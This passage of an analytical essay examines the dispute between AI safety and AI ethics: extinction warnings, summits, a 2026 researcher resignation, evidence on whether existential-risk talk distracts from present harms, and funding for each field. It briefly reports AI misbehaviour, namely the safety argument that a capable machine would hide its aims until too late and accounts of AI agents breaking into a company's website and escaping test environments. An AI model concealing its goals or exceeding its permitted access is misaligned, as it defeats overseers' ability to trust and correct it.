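Whittaker also disputed the danger itself. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. The first objection misses Hinton's point, since he worried that machines smarter than people could gain control over them, and a machine might do that without being conscious. The objection about servers is more relevant. AI safety researchers usually reply that a clever enough machine would hide its aims until it was too late, so the dispute again depends on how capable such machines can become.

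Hinton and Whittaker also used the word "existential" differently. In AI safety it refers to human extinction, or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whittaker used it for harm that ruins the lives of particular people, and she found it "stunning" that anyone could deny that discrimination against Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers was existential in this sense. She heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." In his sense of the word, Hinton was only saying that biased software won't end the species, which few people would dispute. But he was speaking on television about a woman who had lost her job over these problems, and "not as existentially serious" made them sound less serious overall.

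Bengio, by contrast, told O'Brien in the same week that short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious, and he had warned about biased data and automated weapons for years. Hinton also drew criticism from outside AI ethics. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, complained that talk of extinction was harming practical policy work. The Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems.

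### The extinction statement and *Nature*

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred other professors signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Aaronson also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has written critically about the factions in this debate.

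Critics focused on the executives. Gebru objected to hearing such warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies, and others suspected that the companies wanted to look powerful or to shape regulation in their own favour. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting an executive but weaker grounds for distrusting the statement, since many signatories had no company to promote. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, had tried to answer the other usual objection in advance by listing bias and misinformation among AI's urgent risks and saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

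In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called this inappropriate and irresponsible. Both have led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own subject.

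Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more original argument, drawn from risk management, was that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They recalled the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure in at most 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price and Connelly suggested the standard of commercial aviation, which has roughly three serious accidents a year and 100,000 flights a day, or about one accident in ten million flights. They took no position on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and argued only that *Nature*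 could not possibly have shown the risk to be below that level.

Price and Connelly admit that the comparison with Challenger is imperfect. Those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built the machine that Hinton fears. Their answer also doesn't quite address the editorial. The lines they quote from *Nature* are about whether talking about extinction is constructive, and a risk can be real even if talking about it does more harm than good. Settling whether such talk is constructive would require evidence on whether it takes attention away from anything else, and neither text provides any.

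### The Bletchley summit

The British government chose catastrophic risk as the focus of its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group organised the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress. The signatories included Amnesty International, union federations representing tens of millions of workers, and the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its criticism of the technology industry.

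They objected that the summit was a "closed door event" at which the corporations building the most advanced systems would help write the rules, while the workers and communities most affected had hardly any place. They also considered the agenda "overly focused on speculation" and wanted it to deal with people fired by algorithm or profiled by lenders according to their postcode. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were themselves using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. If she was right, the government had a self-interested reason to prefer a summit about the future.

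Sunak had already given his own reason in a speech on 26 October, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. He said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk right now, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. Price and Connelly had made much the same argument. It might justify putting extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't explain why unions had so little part in the discussion.

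The organisations called future risks remote and speculative, without claiming they were imaginary, and wrote that tackling today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, had made a very similar argument in the *Time* magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, writing that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction.

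Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, tried to include both sides in a speech at the US embassy in London on the day the summit opened. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, and that other threats "to many people, also feel existential". When a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

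One of the most senior politicians in the world was now using the word as Whittaker had. To back it up, Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models, and $200 million from ten philanthropies for causes that included workers' rights and the prevention of discrimination. Her definition made AI ethics part of AI safety, but her examples of danger to humanity all involved people misusing AI. She did not mention the possibility of a machine escaping human control, which Hinton had resigned to warn about and which the two fields disagree about most.

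### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 a warning about extinction reached a far larger audience. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He added that the teams developing the technology "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade ends.

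His post had more than 115 million views by the following day, though it contained little new. Huamani (2026) described it as an echo of concerns already raised inside and outside the industry, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread when so many similar warnings had not. Ghaffary's explanation, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, is that Americans were already pessimistic about AI, staff in the industry were increasingly anxious, and many observers had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's website.

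Several former colleagues supported Coxon, as did politicians who agree on little else. Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders and the singer Sheryl Crow also supported Coxon.

Coxon's colleagues could confirm or deny his most striking claim, which was about what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there did worry about this scenario. One researcher at the company put the chance that AI eliminates all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Nobody had surveyed the teams properly, so it remains unclear how many share the belief, but Coxon didn't invent it.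 That doesn't make the belief true, and the technology newsletter Big Technology called such percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics.

The mockery mostly repeated the familiar charge that talk of doom is marketing for AI companies. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation, because he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Big Technology also rejected the charge, because calls for hearings and pauses could hurt both companies just as they prepared to sell shares to the public, though it noted that whistleblowers can gain book deals and podcast appearances.

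This is a good defence of Coxon, but it doesn't refute the older criticism from AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true. A company could therefore profit from a person's warning even if he meant it sincerely and lost money by giving it.

Gebru evidently still holds a version of this view. The Argentine outlet MDZ summarised her position that month in *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, which does not mention Coxon. By its account, she thinks that OpenAI uses complicated mathematical results to impress laypeople and spread a false story about a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist, and that politicians then legislate from press releases instead of asking mathematicians, while bias and disinformation go on hurting people. The summary is second-hand but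 consistent with what she and her co-authors wrote in 2023.

Bender, AI Now and DAIR do not appear to have made a comparable public response to Coxon. Ghaffary's article quotes researchers, company spokespeople and members of Congress, but nobody from AI ethics. When Hinton left Google three years earlier, O'Brien reported Mitchell's opinion of him.

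## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The *Nature* editorial, the open letter to Rishi Sunak and many of Hinton's critics relied on the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political will away from the harm AI already does. People had this worry before the disputes of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews from before the release of ChatGPT, a humanities scholar remarks that the stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books are so wonderful that superintelligence becomes "a very easy thing to talk about", whether or not it is the greatest risk.

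The argument has four steps:

1. People and institutions have limited attention.
2. Existential risk takes a growing share of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.
4. With less attention, they get less remedy.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the fullest case that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Three Montreal computer scientists and a Google vice president wrote it after the extinction statement of May 2023 (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al.). They point out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can't study every danger at once, and money goes to whatever a society calls a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention tends to concentrate on one issue. They also worry that limits on releasing AI models openly, which make sense if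 the aim is to stop a dangerous AI from spreading, could get in the way of efforts to make AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies.

Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, because they think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. They still want research on it to continue. If the danger is what Whittaker called a "ghost story", any attention it gets is wasted, even if present harms lose none. But some loss of attention to bias might be justified if the danger is as real as Häggström believes. He thinks whether the danger is real is perhaps a more crucial question than whether it distracts from present harms, though researchers can at least measure distraction.

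### What the warnings do and what companies want

Many critics go further and claim that AI companies want the distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies to the cigarette makers of 1953, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could handle what they had built.

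Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and a few months after that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence shows how far the idea had spread, but not that it caused the weakening or that anyone had planned it. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed that a story worked than that they had a secret plan. He also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out the professors who signed it.

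*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that advertising danger would be a risky strategy for an AI company, because it invites regulation. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) The paper also mentions a July 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. That looks odd for a company that wants to advertise danger, although a company could well talk about a distant danger while keeping quiet about a specific one.

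Whether warnings of extinction are sincere doesn't determine whether they crowd out other concerns. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that the warnings had the effects critics usually name. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. Technology executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but executives in other industries have had similar influence while playing down the dangers of their products.

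### Is there only so much attention to go round?

Any single institution has limited attention. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, describes members of Congress dividing their limited time among hundreds of policy areas, their campaigns and their constituents. But the distraction argument holds only if the attention available for AI specifically is fixed, or nearly so.

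Häggström explains why talk of extinction might not draw attention away from present harms. He treats AI safety and AI ethics as neighbouring fields within a larger one, which covers all systematic thinking about what AI does to society. If the larger field has a fixed amount of attention, whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics must lose. But interest in AI safety may also make people care more about the larger field, and some of that interest can extend to AI ethics.

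Suppose C starts with 100 units of attention, 60 of which go to ethics. After the extinction warnings, the share that goes to ethics falls to 40%. If the total is still 100, ethics drops to 40 units. If the total has grown to 150, ethics still has 60. If it has grown to 200, ethics has 80, although safety now has 120. In general, ethics gains attention when the total grows by a larger factor than the old ethics share divided by the new one, in this case 60/40 = 1.5.

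But the comparison with the year before can mislead, because ChatGPT was already drawing attention to AI. Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have raised the pool to 180 and left ethics with its 60% share, or 108 units. If the warnings then raise the pool to 200 and cut the share to 40%, ethics has 80 units, which is 20 more than at the start but 28 fewer than it would have had without the warnings. A rise in the count after the spring of 2023 is therefore not enough to refute the distraction argument.

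Some resources, such as time at a summit, are fixed. The Bletchley summit had four roundtables on risk, and three dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government had explained beforehand that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable way to plan one meeting, since extinction would affect every country, but extinction did take up time at the summit that could have gone to present harms.

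### How much attention does extinction get?

Extinction has received less news coverage than critics of extinction talk sometimes imply. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described a negative effect and to sort the effects by type. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, risks to legal rights in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%.

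The first two categories are broad, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, so existential risk got more than half as much coverage as either. It got nearly four times as much as AI's damage to the environment, which appeared in 1.86%.

The classification was also rough. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases in a hand-labelled sample, and in a few of these, over a third of what the model flagged did not belong. An average over almost three years does not show whether the share was growing, and it counts a front-page story the same as a brief item. The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-biased American outlets focused most on social, economic and environmental risk, while right-biased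 outlets focused most on misuse by malicious actors.

An average can also hide a sudden burst of coverage, such as the one in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that Coxon's resignation drew orders of magnitude more media attention than the break-ins by swarms of AI agents earlier that summer. They reasoned that hacks are in the news every day and the break-ins had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas it is easy to feel strongly about everyone dying. AI safety researchers were also eager to talk to journalists as soon as there was a newsworthy event, so the difference could be explained without a conspiracy.

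This is the best recent evidence that extinction can dominate the news, but it is an observation, not a count of articles. It also compares two safety stories, since people in AI ethics don't usually count agents escaping their test environment among present harms. And because the break-ins came first, Coxon's warning can't be why they missed out on headlines in July and August. If Ghaffary is right that the break-ins helped the warning spread, the two stories reinforced each other.

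Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish concern from salience. Many people say they are worried about AI when asked, but in Gallup polls only about half a percent of respondents name AI, or advances in technology generally, as the country's most important issue. In terms of Häggström's model, the public's pool of attention for AI is tiny and could grow many times over before it reached any natural limit.

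Talk of extinction hasn't been an especially effective way to increase public attention to AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, reported that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's post, published ten months later, did get people's attention, but it is only a month old, so it's too soon to tell whether that attention will last.

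Politicians may react differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, credits three campaigners at ControlAI with using the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. The post still recommends a different message for voters.

Extinction has received little attention in American state politics, however. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Of these, 61% mentioned unfair discrimination, about one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. The committees advise legislators but don't set the agenda, and the totals combine older and newer reports. Still, the absence of existential risk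 from these reports counts against the view that it has taken over lawmaking.

### Did present harms lose attention?

Erich Grunewald made the first serious attempt to check for this effect in a comparison published in late 2023. Häggström relies on it, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. He looked at what happened to AI ethics after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Policymakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. The main foundations that support AI ethics also kept making grants to organisations in the field, including Gebru's and Buolamwini's.

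ChatGPT could explain much of this, so Grunewald also tried to isolate the effect of the warnings in Google search data from January 2022 onwards. His statistical model estimated how searches for 14 ethics topics, people and organisations changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. (A rise of 0.3 would move a week from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.) Searches for copyright, a subject that goes well beyond AI, fell by 0.3.

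Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but in his own figures searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1 (95% interval −0.24 to −0.02). The effect is small, and the model assumes that nothing else moved both kinds of search at once, which he admits is unrealistic. The model also estimates that existential risk raised searches for Yudkowsky by only 0.1, though few people are more closely connected with the subject. A method that can barely detect that effect is unlikely to detect a modest loss elsewhere.

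Experiments avoid the problem of ChatGPT because the researcher decides who hears about what. Friedrich ran a small one with 82 people in 2023, as a project for a course on AI safety. Some participants answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with AI bias. Those who started with safety were no less concerned about bias on any of three measures (how significant the problem was, support for policy and support for research funding). Their support for policy was higher, with a coefficient of 0.23. Starting with bias had no significant effect on concern about safety.

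Häggström presents this as evidence that worry about safety can help AI ethics, but the experiment was too small to show this convincingly. It made six comparisons, three in each direction. If these were independent, at least one would look significant by chance about a quarter of the time. With two groups of about 41, Friedrich could reliably have detected only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, and so might easily have missed a moderate distraction effect.

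### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a far larger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

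Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines had the expected effect on fear of catastrophe, raising AI's perceived capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These are the effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

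| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

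P is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect. The values in the table include a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is statistically significant.

The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms, which fell by 0.42. The P-value for this fall rounded to zero before the correction and was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 after it. Such corrections are normally cautious because they protect against false alarms. Here, though, the reassuring conclusion is that nothing happened, and a strict correction makes that conclusion easier to reach.

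The fall did not recur in the third and largest study, which is the better reason to discount it. The published effects and uncorrected P-values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scales, so ratings of immediate harms probably did not fall by more than about 0.2 points on any of the three. However, half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one immediate harm instead of all of them, so the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing.

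The title makes a stronger claim than the text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstated the result, taking it to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

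The experiments established that reading five alarming headlines doesn't make ordinary people much less worried about bias or jobs. But the published test of distraction uses ratings, and a participant can rate every risk ten out of ten. The researchers also asked people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but that test doesn't use the rankings. In practice, an editor who puts Coxon on the front page has to leave another story off it, a legislator who holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon for one on automated welfare decisions, and a foundation has to divide a fixed sum. The experiments didn't test how editors, legislators or funders make these choices, and reading five headlines once is a poor substitute for months of coverage. The experiments also measured concern rather than salience, so someone might stay just as worried about biased hiring software but never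 think about it unprompted.

### Does attention bring a remedy?

Even a measurable loss of attention would matter only if attention led to action, and often it doesn't. Between June and November 2023, while extinction was in the headlines, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, electoral interference and deepfakes. Grunewald sees these bills as a sign that lawmakers had not forgotten present harms, but a bill that is introduced may never pass.

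Narayanan and Kapoor give a more striking example from public health. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Even COVID, which got as much attention as any event in living memory, led to only a fraction of the necessary funding. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation. Addressing present harms from AI takes less foresight, because the victims already exist, but attention alone may not help them much either.

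California's lawmaking in 2024 provides some evidence that talk of catastrophic risk doesn't prevent action on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills that year on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models, arguing that it ignored the dangers of smaller, specialised models and could hinder innovation. The example doesn't show that the vetoed bill took no attention away from present harms, because the legislature must have spent time on it before it reached Newsom.

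The 18 state reports suggest that the benefits of AI, rather than talk of extinction, compete with present harms for attention. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in various sectors. For government services, benefits got 83% of the possible score and risks 58%. For health, the figures were 63% and 47%. The reports described several benefits for agriculture and no risks. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Vermont's committee wanted immediate investment but recommended no new state regulation of AI for the time being.

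## Who gets the money and the jobs?

Funding is better documented than attention, and some versions of the distraction argument are explicitly about money. In October 2023 Buolamwini warned that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention."

AI safety does get far more from philanthropists than AI ethics, and the gap has widened quickly. Beyond that, the accounts are patchy for both fields. These are rough yearly figures:

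| Source of money | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and donors, 2025 | $500 million to $550 million | no total |
| Foundations and donors, 2026 | $1.8 billion expected | about $100 million from the largest pledge |
| Governments | £66 million for the British institute alone | scattered research grants, no total |
| Universities | no total | no total, but probably the main source |
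| AI companies | unpublished | unpublished |

### Safety: one large donor and a few governments

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to get other top mathematicians working on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation about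 the grant.

Even for this one funder, the 2025 figure depends on the source and what it includes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical research alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grantseekers and grantmakers, gives $400 million, based on public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Both figures are for grants committed, which organisations may take several years to spend.

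The bulletin lists ten other funders. All the rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Using Coefficient's own figure lowers the 2025 total to about $500 million. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another. Some of the forecasts are also crude. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was calculated by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year.

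The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is just as uncertain. The foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged to give away $1 billion within a year for all purposes (Fortune, 2026). The bulletin's figure is a guess that a quarter of this will go to "AI resilience", which includes model safety and biosecurity but also AI's effect on young people, a subject many would call AI ethics.

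The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has £66 million (about $90 million) per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers. The institute reports £27 million for the project from a coalition of partners, but some of that money may already be included in the £66 million. Its American counterpart started in 2024 with up to $10 million from Congress.

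*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, claims that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may have been true then, depending on how much public research counts as safety, but it looks doubtful for 2026. The analysis also finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although the subject gets a lot of scientific attention. One likely reason is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this work themselves, and grant lists don't include their spending.

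The companies don't publish those budgets, and any figure would be debatable because training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, is alignment research but also makes the product easier to sell. The sums are probably large. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. A hundred researchers at $1 million each would cost more than the British institute.

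Philanthropy also funds the training of many of the people who take these jobs. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a research training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, whose wife works at MATS, alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. People also move between companies and government. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

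### Ethics: foundations, and universities that nobody adds up

The largest pledge on the ethics side is Humanity AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the developers' control over the technology.

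AI ethics in the narrow sense will get less than the full $500 million. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, labour and security as the priorities. Security includes automated lending decisions, a classic ethics subject, but the education money could go to a school that just wants to use AI well. The foundations will make many of the grants through their own programmes, and some of these might have happened without the pledge. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar had already joined a similar pledge of more than $200 million in November 2023, so adding the two together could count some money twice.

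So far the shared fund has made fairly small grants. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists 12 recipients that share $8 million. Gebru's institute, AI Now and the Council on Foreign Relations got $500,000 each, though few people would call the Council an AI ethics organisation. Data & Society, a research group, leads a $3 million project to give communities a say in how AI is used. The whole round is smaller than Tsimerman's grant. The other $10 million is for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts.

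Comparing these pledges with Coefficient's budget exaggerates the gap between the fields, because much of the work in AI ethics is done at universities. A sociologist who studies welfare algorithms may have a permanent post funded by tuition fees and public money, so lists of AI grants don't include her salary. Roytburg and Miller's headcount supports this, since the two fields were much closer in number of authors than they are in philanthropic money.

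Public research grants are also hard to place in the table, because some of the money is private. America's National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI and split the cost with Amazon. It later ran a programme of the same size on safe machine learning, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a donor to AI safety work.

### Cuts to company teams

Companies cut their ethics teams first. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, he laid off nearly all of Rumman Chowdhury's group, which had studied bias in the site's algorithms. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. The company reduced it to about seven in a reorganisation and eliminated it in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and broke up its Responsible AI team a year later, moving most of that team's members to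 generative AI.

The companies continued some of their ethics work. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its overall investment in the area was growing. But the team it cut had helped product designers apply those rules, and the cut came just as Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its products.

Safety teams later faced cuts too. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and former staff told reporters that the team never got its 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. In October 2024 it also broke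 up a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it broke up its small mission alignment team.

The two sets of cuts left people in different positions. Twitter and Microsoft dismissed ethics staff during industry-wide layoffs. The heads of superalignment chose to leave, and Leike was working at Anthropic within weeks. Coefficient now runs a programme, Project Tailwind, to encourage employees of AI companies to start their own safety projects. Ethics researchers who leave a company have no support on that scale.

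### Who pays the advisers in Congress?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped launch. Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them and places them in government offices or think tanks. Some of its fellows worked for congressional committees that deal with AI.

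Critics argued that a donor preoccupied with extinction was supplying staff who would help write the rules, and that these fellows would draw politicians' attention away from bias and surveillance. They also saw a conflict of interest, because requiring a licence for the most powerful models could protect leading companies from smaller rivals, and the funder had ties to two of those leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and McQue notes that he now works there.

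Horizon replied that donors have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work, and that it doesn't ask fellows to promote any policy. Its defenders could add that privately funded scientists have advised Congress for decades, because Congress has few technical experts of its own. Politico later reported that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were also paying for another group of AI fellows in the Senate.

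Horizon's reply deals with instructions, but a funder can have influence without giving any. If the people who apply for an AI fellowship are mostly worried about catastrophe, an office that accepts a free expert gets that outlook too, even if nobody acts improperly. An office that wants an expert on housing discrimination may have to pay the salary itself. Still, the critics did not trace any particular law to a fellow, and President Biden's executive order that same month covered present harms too. The question still matters, since Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

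### Does one field's money come out of the other's?

The main funders' records show little sign that any foundation cut its ethics grants to pay for safety, which would be the clearest evidence of crowding out. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have long been in the field, and that few newly converted donors have given large sums.

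The main ethics funders did not obviously lose interest after the extinction warnings of 2023 either. Ford had given Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, a higher annual rate. That month it also gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to her up to then.

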